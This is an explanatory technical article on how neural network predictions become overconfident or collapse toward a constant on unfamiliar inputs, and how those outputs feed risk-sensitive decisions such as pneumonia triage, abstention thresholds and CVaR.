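# Acting on neural network predictions when inputs are unfamiliar: overconfident and collapsed outputs in risk-sensitive decisions

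## From prediction to decision

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which engineers set by fitting the function to examples. After training, it produces an output for any input of the right format. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal returns ten probabilities even for a photograph of a bicycle, because its final layer can produce nothing else. Doctors, forecasters, aid agencies and automated systems act on such outputs, often without knowing whether the input resembled the training examples. If it did not, the output may be confidently wrong. It may also have moved toward a value that is nearly the same for every unfamiliar input, so it provides almost no information about the particular case.

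*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes a decision in terms of a hidden state of the world, an observation that depends on it, an action, and a utility that depends on both the state and the action. With a chest X-ray, for example, the state is whether the patient has pneumonia, the observation is the image, and a network turns the image into a probability of pneumonia. A doctor then treats the patient, sends the patient home or orders another test. The loss, which is utility with its sign reversed, is the harm and expense that follow. The prediction affects the loss only through the doctor's choice, so an error that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to the loss, but even a small error can add a great deal if the probability is near the point where the choice changes.

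### Unfamiliar inputs and changing populations

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. For example, a child's X-ray is OOD for a network trained only on X-rays of adults. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to anything from statistical changes in raw sensor data to a change in what the data depict.

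Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the label is useful only if P(y | x) is stable, and a hospital that revises its treatment protocols can change that relation without any change in its patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, add that an evaluator who has no outcomes from the new site cannot directly test whether P(y | x) is stable.

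A network can still predict well on unfamiliar inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables of data, describes four datasets on which all five standard shift detectors separated new data from old with a score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet accuracy on those datasets fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. Unfamiliarity is therefore a reason to doubt the output and look further, but refusing every unfamiliar input will discard some good predictions.

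A base rate is the overall frequency of an outcome in a population. If 5 of every 100 patients at a hospital have pneumonia, the base rate there is 5%. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) considers hospitals where disease rates differ but symptoms look the same. Suppose a mark on an X-ray is ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the mark has about a 34% chance of pneumonia at a hospital where the base rate is 5%, and about an 81% chance at one where it is 30%. This is not covariate shift, because the correct prediction for the same image changes between hospitals. A network that has learned the first hospital's base rate will be wrong at the second.

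A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies among cases that receive the same prediction. For example, tasks on which a system reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). A model calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the usual corrections applied to a network's probabilities after training helped less as inputs moved away from the training data, and in extreme cases made calibration worse. Overconfidence also varies between generations of models. The same study found recent models underconfident on familiar inputs, whereas earlier ones had been overconfident.

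A predictor can also be well calibrated but useless because it lacks informativeness, the degree to which its predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores its observation and always returns the base rate. If 30% of patients have pneumonia and the predictor outputs 30% for every patient, the stated probability matches the observed frequency exactly but doesn't help distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

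### Choosing an action

A risk-neutral agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the predicted distribution. For each action a, it multiplies the loss in each possible state by the predicted probability of that state, and adds up:

expected loss of a = Σ p(s | o) × L(s, a), summed over the states s

Suppose a network looks at a patient's image and predicts a 5% probability of pneumonia. Sending the patient home carries a loss of 100 units if the disease is present and none otherwise, while treatment carries a loss of 10 units either way. The expected loss is 5 for sending the patient home and 10 for treatment, so a risk-neutral doctor would send the patient home. Treatment becomes the better choice when the probability exceeds 10%. If 20% of patients with this kind of image actually have pneumonia, the expected loss from sending each one home is 20, but the doctor can't tell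 from the network's prediction that it is too low.

Simeone proves that if a predictor is calibrated, acting as though its output were the true probability is the best policy, on average, among all policies that see only that output. When the output is always 30%, this guarantees only that the policy chooses the best single action for everybody.

Some decision-makers care about more than the average. A risk-sensitive policy weighs severe outcomes more heavily than their average contribution to loss, and two measures from finance make this precise. Fix a tail probability τ, say 10%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number t such that the loss is at most t with probability at least 1 − τ. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst τ share of outcomes. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use a form due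 to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / τ }

The pneumonia decision is a two-outcome gamble against a certain loss, and the measures disagree about it.

| Measure | Send home (100 with probability 5%, otherwise 0) | Treat (10 for certain) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 10 | Send home |
| VaR, τ = 10% | 0 | 10 | Send home |
| CVaR, τ = 10% | 50 | 10 | Treat |

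CVaR is 50 because half of the worst tenth of outcomes are missed cases, each with a loss of 100, and the other half are harmless. VaR is zero because missed cases, at 5%, are rarer than the 10% tail. It would still be zero if each missed case had a loss of 1,000, which illustrates Simeone's point that VaR limits how often a failure occurs, not how severe it is. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. Every loss in this gamble is at least zero, so the shorthand would give the plain average of 5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives both the shorthand and the minimum form, and notes that the minimum form stays valid without continuity assumptions.

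Risk aversion does not protect against a wrong probability. If the network had returned 0.1% instead of 5%, the calculated CVaR of sending the patient home would be 1, and the risk-averse doctor would also send the patient home. Löhr and colleagues point out more generally that probability estimates are prone to error in the tail, where CVaR is sensitive to them, and that risk-averse methods that ignore this may fail in the situations the model has learned least about.

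### When to answer at all

Many decision problems include the option of abstention, which means declining to act on the prediction, or of deferral, which means passing the case to a person, a test or another system. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, study a simple version in which a correct classification earns +1, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining earns 0. Write c for the penalty and p for the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score from answering is

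p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p > c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.8 for a penalty of 4, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same relation in reverse, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake to make t the right confidence threshold.

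The score of 0 for abstaining is a convention. A second opinion costs money, and a delayed diagnosis can be worse. If abstaining scores −k instead, the threshold falls to (c − k)/(1 + c), which is 0.6 when c = 4 and k = 1.

The rule is much older than deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between error and rejection rates. Chow's version assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and r to a rejection, and the system should reject unless the highest class probability exceeds 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses r = 0.2 as an example, which gives the same 0.8 threshold as the +1, −4 and 0 payoffs. The thresholds match because rescaling those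 payoffs to a loss of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one gives abstaining a loss of 1/(1 + c), or 0.2 with c = 4.

An agent that follows this rule is risk-neutral, though it may look cautious. Its caution comes entirely from the size of the penalty. An agent that judged each answer by its CVaR would need more confidence before answering. With τ = 10% and c = 4, the worst tenth of outcomes averages zero when errors make up a fifth of it, which means an overall error probability of 2%. The confidence threshold therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.98. In general, the threshold is 1 − τ/(1 + c).

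All of these thresholds assume that p is the true probability of being correct. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose class is unclear, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data. A threshold on p suits ambiguous inputs because the training data contain many similar cases with varied outcomes. For a novel input, the training data contain few or no similar cases, so training did not tie p to an observed frequency.

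Two quantities describe how a system with an abstention option performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) plots one against the other as a risk–coverage curve. If a system answers 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk 5%. The average score per case, counting abstentions as zero, is

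coverage × [1 − (1 + c) × selective risk]

which comes to 0.3 here for c = 4. At that penalty a system with a selective risk above 20% does worse than one that never answers, whatever its coverage. Where nobody can put a credible figure on c, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to cap the selective risk and maximize coverage under the cap.

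Coverage and selective risk can improve together if the confidence score gets better at ranking answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, with a scoring rule equivalent to the one above. On the TriviaQA question set, a filter based on the model's own confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separately trained selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The selector also beat the filter on a second question set, NQ-Open, without being readjusted, but its average score there was below zero, the score for always abstaining.

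### Overconfident and collapsed outputs

A prediction is overconfident when its stated probability is more extreme, or its stated spread narrower, than its accuracy warrants. A collapsed prediction is nearly the same whatever the input. Kang and colleagues found that this nearly constant output is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. For an ordinary classifier, that solution is the class frequencies in the training data.

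If a system answers only when its highest predicted probability is above 0.8, an overconfident prediction of 0.97 triggers an answer. A collapsed output, which is close to the class frequencies in the training data, usually doesn't if the classes were about equally common. With ten such classes, each gets a probability of roughly 0.1. But if one class made up 90% of the training data, its probability is about 0.9, and the system gives the same answer to every unfamiliar input whose output collapses.

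Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network will give overconfident or collapsed outputs on unfamiliar inputs. It is the share of held-out examples for which the most probable class is the right one, and those examples usually come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a network errs on 2% of familiar cases and 40% of unusual ones, and unusual cases are 5% of the test set. The measured error is 3.9%. At a site where half the cases are unusual, the same network's error is 21%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) also shows, in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, that the same training procedure can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

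Accuracy also leaves out the model's confidence. A correct answer counts the same at a probability of 0.55 as at 0.99, and so does a wrong one. A model that always outputs "no pneumonia" is 95% accurate when 5% of patients have pneumonia. Rabanser and colleagues raise a similar objection to judging AI agents by their success rate. An agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random, and a formatting error counts the same as deleting a file.

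Testing the network on the new site's patients would help, but their outcomes are often missing. Ulichney and Coston point out that hospitals observe many outcomes only for patients who received follow-up tests, monitoring or treatment, and that the prediction model may have influenced who received them.

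## Why predictions drift toward a constant

Kang and colleagues reported that neural networks' predictions often move closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) as inputs become more OOD. Many researchers had expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and often to be wrong with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions*, an earlier version of the study, introduced the idea, and the full paper followed at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already found in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs. Kang and colleagues proposed that this is one case of a wider tendency, which also affects networks that predict quantities such as a person's age.

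### The optimal constant solution

The OCS is the best single output for all the training examples. As a formula, it is

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) Σ ℒ(f, yᵢ), summed over the N training examples

where yᵢ is the label of example i and ℒ is the training loss. The inputs don't appear in the formula, so f* depends only on the labels and the loss.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Let πₖ be the share of training examples in class k, and qₖ the probability that the constant output gives to that class. The average loss is then

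−Σ πₖ log qₖ = −Σ πₖ log πₖ + KL(π ‖ q)

If a network gives the same prediction q for every input, its average cross-entropy loss is H(π) + KL(π ‖ q), where π is the class frequencies in the training data and H(π) is their entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ q) = Σ πₖ log(πₖ/qₖ), is zero when q = π and positive otherwise. Since H(π) doesn't depend on q, the loss is lowest when q = π. This best constant prediction is called the optimal constant solution (OCS). For a network trained on data from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, the OCS is a 30% probability of pneumonia.

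Under squared error, a constant prediction f has average loss (f − ȳ)² + V, where ȳ and V are the mean and variance of the training labels. The best constant is therefore the mean label.

A network trained with a Gaussian likelihood outputs both a mean μ and a variance σ², and its loss on one example is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². Averaged over the training set, a constant output has the loss

log σ² + [V + (ȳ − μ)²] / σ²

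For any σ², the best μ is ȳ, which leaves log σ² + V/σ² to minimize. Its derivative with respect to σ² is 1/σ² − V/σ⁴, which is zero when σ² = V. The OCS is therefore a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training labels.

Under these formulas, a collapsed prediction comes with a warning only if the network also outputs a spread. Suppose two networks estimate age from photographs, and ages in the training set have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20. For a clear photograph of an older man, the Gaussian network might predict 62 with a standard deviation of 5. If its output collapses, it predicts 35 with a standard deviation of 20. The spread is wider because V includes the differences between people as well as the uncertainty about any one of them, and it shows a user that the estimate is vague. The squared-error network moves from 62 to 35 but outputs no measure of uncertainty,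 so a user can't distinguish a collapsed 35 from a well-founded estimate for someone who is 35. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers this kind of failure in some respects more dangerous than a prediction that grows absurdly large, because a plausible mid-range number arouses less suspicion.

### The reversion experiments

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar versions of each. Most of the networks were convolutional, which means they scan an image with small filters. The text model was DistilBERT, a compact version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

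| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | The same kinds of image with artificial corruptions | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches, and renditions in other artistic styles | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome product images | Art, clip art and ordinary photographs of the same categories | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | Different subclasses of the same 17 classes | ResNet18 |
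| BREEDS non-living-26 | Different subclasses of the same 26 classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace photographs, labeled by age | Blurred photographs | A custom convolutional network |

For datasets with class labels, the researchers trained classifiers with cross-entropy. They also trained models with squared error to predict the payoff of naming each class or abstaining. For the skin and face images, which have continuous labels, they used the Gaussian likelihood.

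To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained another classifier to tell it apart from the training set. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier assigns to a test input coming from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly.

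They then measured how far predictions were from the OCS. For the squared-error models, they used the mean squared difference. For the others, they averaged the KL divergence from each predicted distribution to the OCS. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each has a divergence of about 1.80, while one that gives one class 19% and the others 9% each has a divergence of about 0.04.

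As the out-of-distribution (OOD) score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS). This held fairly consistently across the losses, architectures and kinds of shift, but predictions for adversarial images and for faces with added impulse noise moved away from the OCS.

The Gaussian models help distinguish movement toward the OCS from a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make all of a network's outputs smaller. Results from a classifier with equally common classes fit both explanations, because small scores produce nearly equal probabilities, which are also the OCS. In a demonstration with rotated handwritten digits and noisy photographs of cars, the Gaussian models' predicted variance rose as the inputs became stranger. Movement toward the variance of the training labels would explain this increase, but shrinking outputs would not.

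The evidence is much weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks. DistilBERT was the only transformer tested, and to strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that it had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction toward the class frequencies.

Kang and colleagues also describe a weakness in each measure. A network can do well despite a high OOD score. If the test set contains only one kind of image from a varied training set, a classifier can easily tell the sets apart, so the score is high. But the network has seen many such images and will probably handle them well.

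The distance to the OCS is informative only when the test sets have similar label frequencies. Suppose 90% of training examples belong to class A and 10% to class B, and a network always gives the correct class a probability of 99%. Its predictions diverge from the OCS by about 0.07 for examples of A and 2.22 for examples of B. The average is 1.15 on a test set split evenly between the classes. On a test set containing only A it is 0.07, so the predictions seem to have nearly collapsed even though they are all confident and correct.

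### How the signal fades

A layer of a network receives features φ, a list of numbers that the previous layers computed from the input. It multiplies φ by a weight matrix W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The biases are the same for every input, so the layer's output depends on the input only through Wφ.

A weight matrix responds more strongly to some directions than to others. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by 0.1 turns the features (5, 0) into (10, 0), but turns (0, 5) into (0, 0.5). The two inputs have the same length, but the first result is twenty times as long as the second. Training fits the matrices to the features of training examples, so those features tend to lie along directions to which the matrices respond strongly. The features of an unfamiliar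 input may lie along directions to which the matrices respond weakly.

Kang and colleagues looked for this in a small network trained on handwritten digits and in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10. They compared the average squared size of Wφ for familiar and unfamiliar images at different layers. In the later layers, Wφ became smaller as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, and this shrinkage was greater in deeper layers. The share of each feature vector that lay along the directions to which the next matrix responds most strongly also fell.

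Once the signal is weak, biases largely determine the output. Suppose a network's biases alone would give a patient a 30% probability of pneumonia, which is a log-odds of −0.85. The signal from a familiar X-ray adds 5 to the log-odds, which raises the output to 98%. If an unfamiliar feature of the X-ray cuts the signal to a tenth of its strength, the output is only 41%, and at a hundredth it is 31%, even if the X-ray still shows clear signs of pneumonia.

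Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage trends in otherwise identical networks trained with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither. Many networks use normalization layers to rescale features, which might be expected to undo the shrinkage. A ResNet50 tested on ImageNet sketches and renditions also showed similar trends. All the networks in this part of the study were convolutional, so it gives no direct evidence about the features inside transformers.

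### Why the biases approximate the OCS

A fading signal explains why predictions become alike, but not why they approach the OCS rather than some other constant. To test this, Kang and colleagues set Wφ to zero at one of the final layers and computed the output from the remaining biases and layers. The output was close to the OCS in both settings they show, one with cross-entropy and one with squared error.

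Part of the reason lies in the final layer. The derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to the bias for class k is the network's average predicted probability for that class minus the class's frequency. When training has brought this derivative to zero for every class, the average prediction over the training set equals the class frequencies. However, those predictions depend on the inputs as well as the biases, so the biases alone would not necessarily produce the class frequencies.

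Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) offer a further reason in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They found that networks learn the OCS early in training, before their outputs distinguish one input from another. A bias acts like an extra input that equals 1 in every example, so every example helps change it, and the average label has a strong effect from the start. They proved that this happens in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, when the data have a certain symmetry.

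They saw the same early phase in convolutional networks, including some without biases. Ordinary digit images have enough features in common for the weights on those features to act as a bias. When they placed the digit classes in separate parts of a larger image, so that the classes had no features in common, networks without biases no longer moved toward the OCS first. This may complicate Kang and colleagues' explanation, because if a network stores part of its constant in weights that depend on common features, an input without those features could weaken the constant along with the rest of the signal.

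These results concern the start of training, and later training could move the biases elsewhere. The results make it more plausible, but don't prove, that a finished network's biases are near the OCS.

### What the theory proves and assumes

Kang and colleagues also mathematically analyze a simpler class of network, with weight matrices and ReLU functions but no biases. These networks are homogeneous, so multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. The labels y are +1 and −1, the output f(x) is a single number, and the loss is exp(−y f(x)). The product y f(x) is the example's margin, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

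For familiar inputs, the theory gives a lower bound on the average size of the features at each layer. This bound is roughly proportional to γ if every training example has a margin of at least γ, the weights are not too large and there is enough data. The bound holds because weights of limited size can't produce a large output from tiny features.

The result for unfamiliar inputs starts from earlier work on gradient flow. That work showed that when the training loss goes to zero, these networks approach a stationary point of a particular problem: make the weights as small as possible while keeping every margin at or above 1. Kang and colleagues' proof assumes that the network reaches the best solution to this problem, and not just a stationary point. They argue that in deep, wide networks the weight matrices at this solution are close to rank one, which means that each responds to almost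 only one direction. If at some layer the average component of the unfamiliar features along that direction is at most ε, then the average size of the output satisfies

average |f(x)| ≲ C₀ × (ε + C₂^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

The theorem assumes rather than proves that the features of unfamiliar inputs miss the direction in question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize this because training never adjusts the network to such inputs, and their measurements in real networks are consistent with it. The bound also doesn't prove that the output disappears, because even with ε = 0, the remaining term doesn't approach zero as the network gets deeper.

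A network without biases can't settle at a nonzero constant, so the researchers add a bias b to the final layer. They show that under gradient flow, b ends up proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples with the smallest margin. They assume that the margin points have about the same label frequencies as the training set, so that b points toward the optimal constant solution (OCS).

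The assumption could fail because the margin points, which are the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, need not be a representative sample of the training data. Suppose 700 of 1,000 training examples have the label +1. For the exponential loss, the best constant (the OCS) is ½ log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. If 14 of 20 margin points are positive, their labels sum to 8, and the bias is positive like the OCS. If only 8 are positive, the sum is −4 and the bias is negative, toward the rarer label. Even when the assumption holds, the result gives only the direction of the bias. In this idealized training process, the weights and bias keep growing, whereas the OCS is a fixed number.

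### Evidence from later studies

Later research has mostly examined parts of the mechanism in other settings, without repeating Kang and colleagues' comparison across datasets and losses. The closest support comes from *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), which studies networks that learn a series of tasks. The paper treats the classes from a network's old tasks as OOD once the network moves to a new task.

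Their theory concerns late training, when the features of each class cluster tightly around the class average and the final layer's weights line up with those averages. They define a class as OOD if its average feature vector is perpendicular to the space that contains the differences between the current classes. The final layer then gives every current class the same score on average, and they also prove the converse. They show that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, pulls the average feature vector of an OOD class toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, for example, the vector's length halves about every 69,000 steps.

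In experiments on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average features of old classes lost almost all their overlap with the current classes soon after the network changed tasks. Classes the network had never seen behaved the same way. This fits Kang and colleagues' account of misaligned features, but equal scores for the current classes match the optimal constant solution (OCS) only when those classes are equally common. The result also concerns averages over a whole class. If a network confidently labeled half the images in an unfamiliar class as cats and half as dogs, its average output would favor neither.

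*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a related result for transformers that learn from examples in their input. In its model, a trained transformer does no better than random guessing when the new features are perpendicular to all those in training. It can do just as badly when the new features lie in the same space as the old ones, so a network can lose its useful signal even without this kind of misalignment.

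It is also unclear how realistic such perpendicular features are. *When to Trust a PFN* contains a theorem about severe shifts that relies on a similar condition, but none of the ten benchmarks with more moderate shifts on which it estimated the condition met it. The proof also relies on a conflict between two training goals, keeping predictions on familiar data correct and changing predictions on new data. This conflict should be weaker when the new data are unfamiliar, and it was weaker on nine of the ten benchmarks, so partial misalignment may be enough for some of the same behavior.

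Findings on feature size are mixed. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that the features of OOD images tend to cluster near zero even after ordinary cross-entropy training. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compared a range of image models and found that natural OOD photographs often have larger features than ImageNet photographs. The second finding doesn't directly contradict Kang and colleagues, who mainly measured the size of Wφ rather than φ. Large features can still produce a small Wφ if they lie along directions that W maps close to zero.

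*TAPIOCA* (2026) presents a harder case. It found that one transformer layer enlarged the features of familiar inputs by a median factor of 1.22 and those of very unfamiliar inputs by a factor of 8.49. Almost all of the enlargement was along a single direction. This could still make the outputs for different inputs similar, since their features would differ mainly in size, but it gives no reason to expect those outputs to be near the OCS.

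A network can also approach a constant because the outputs of its individual units level off. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) shows that networks built from sigmoid or tanh functions, which flatten out for large inputs, approach constant values near the edge of the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, its output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, both far from the OCS of 3, the average of x² over the training range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that layer normalization can keep the outputs of infinitely wide networks bounded far from the training data. A bounded output need not be constant or close to the average label.

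## When predictions stay confident or grow without limit

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the networks that moved toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) took photographs or text as input, which a computer represents with hundreds or thousands of numbers. When a network takes only a few numbers, such as blood-test results, its outputs often keep growing instead as the input moves away from the training data. If the network is a classifier, its probabilities then approach 0 or 1.

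### The last linear piece

A network built from weight matrices and ReLU functions is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so the last linear piece continues beyond the training data.

Suppose a network estimates the probability of a disease from a single blood reading x, and the readings in its training data ran from 2 to 8. Its score for "no disease" is always zero, and its score for "disease" is

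z = −2 + 2 × max(0, x − 4) − max(0, x − 6)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here that gives a disease probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score. When the reading x is above 6, z simplifies to x − 4.

| Reading x | Score z | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 (highest in training) | 4 | 98.2% |
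| 12 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 20 | 16 | 99.99999% |

A reading of 20 might be a typing error or come from a machine that uses different units, but the model gives the patient only about a one in nine million chance of being healthy. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that the slope of the probability with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1. Readings of 20 and 200 therefore give practically the same probability, so the probability no longer shows how unusual the reading is.

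Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in ReLU networks of any depth. If you multiply an input by a growing number α, it eventually enters one of the outermost regions and stays there. Each class's score then changes linearly with α, and the class whose score rises fastest gains a growing lead over the others. Softmax turns this lead into a probability that approaches 1.

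The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical linear parts in the outer region. The blood-test network does not meet this condition for readings below 4, where both scores are flat and the probability stays at 12%. Hein and colleagues consider identical linear parts hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant, only moves the overconfidence to more extreme readings. Dividing by 10 lowers the probability to 83% at a reading of 20, but also to 60% at a reading of 8, and a reading of 100 still gives 99.99%. An option to abstain when the probability is low doesn't help either, because the probability at these extreme readings is high.

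*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) proves that one growing input is enough to make a model nearly certain. The paper's model predicts a patient's disease stage from a brain scan, the date and the patient's history. While the date grows, a fixed scan only adds a constant to the first layer, so Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to the date alone. If a patient's records run from 2005 to 2008, the model may put nearly all the probability on one stage when given a scan from 2025.

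As a remedy, Hoffmann and Klein average the predictions over many plausible sets of final-layer weights. Suppose the slope of the blood-test network's last piece has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across these sets. About 16% of the slopes are then negative, so the averaged probability for very high readings levels off near 84%.

### How soon it happens, and when it is right

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the linear behavior begins close to the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks outside the training range, the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes only a limit, so without these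 results it might matter only for very distant inputs.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested four kinds of ReLU network on synthetic data with two inputs and two classes. Each network also estimated how uncertain its probabilities were. All four were reasonably well calibrated on familiar inputs, most of which lay within 20 or 30 units of the center. At distances of 700 to 1,000 units, their estimates of this uncertainty were almost zero. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions tend to return to a default far from its data, gave probabilities closer to 0.5 in the sparse outer part of the data.

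High confidence far from the data isn't always wrong, though. On one of the two datasets, the networks' probabilities in that sparse outer part almost perfectly matched the true frequencies, and the Gaussian process was underconfident. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their small synthetic datasets.

Networks that predict quantities have no softmax to bound their outputs, so their errors can grow without limit. When Rocha and colleagues used ReLU instead of sigmoid functions in their x² experiment, the network continued past the training range in a straight line, keeping its slope of about 6 from near the edge. Above x = 3, its predictions are therefore roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

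They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network fitting x² usually needs some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left. Of 15 trained networks, 14 grew without limit on both sides. In the exception, every unit grew to the right, so on the left the output returned to the network's bias.

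Continuing the last linear piece is correct if the true relation is also piecewise linear and the training data include all its bends. For example, a ReLU network trained on |x| around zero extrapolates with almost no error. Xu and colleagues proved that infinitely wide two-layer networks can learn a linear relation everywhere if they have enough training data extending in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs took only positive or only negative values in training.

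### What one normalization layer changes

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a list of features and divides the result by their standard deviation. The lists (2, 4, 6) and (200, 400, 600) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the layer removes the overall size of the features and keeps their pattern.

Ziomek and colleagues studied how layer normalization affects infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activation functions. Without layer normalization, at least one finite training set leads to a network whose output, averaged over random starting weights, has no upper limit. With at least one layer normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded for every training set.

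The proof uses the fact that these networks' average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. The similarity function is the neural tangent kernel, Θ. Without layer normalization, Θ grows with the size of the input. With it, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, and a standard inequality for kernels gives

|f(x)| ≤ √C × √(yᵀK⁻¹y)

where y is the list of training labels and K contains the similarities between training inputs. The right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so the limit holds at any distance. It can still be far outside the range of the labels, for instance if two nearly identical training inputs have different labels.

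The guarantee also depends on how gradient descent trains the network. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalization can have weights that minimize the training loss but still allow arbitrarily large outputs.

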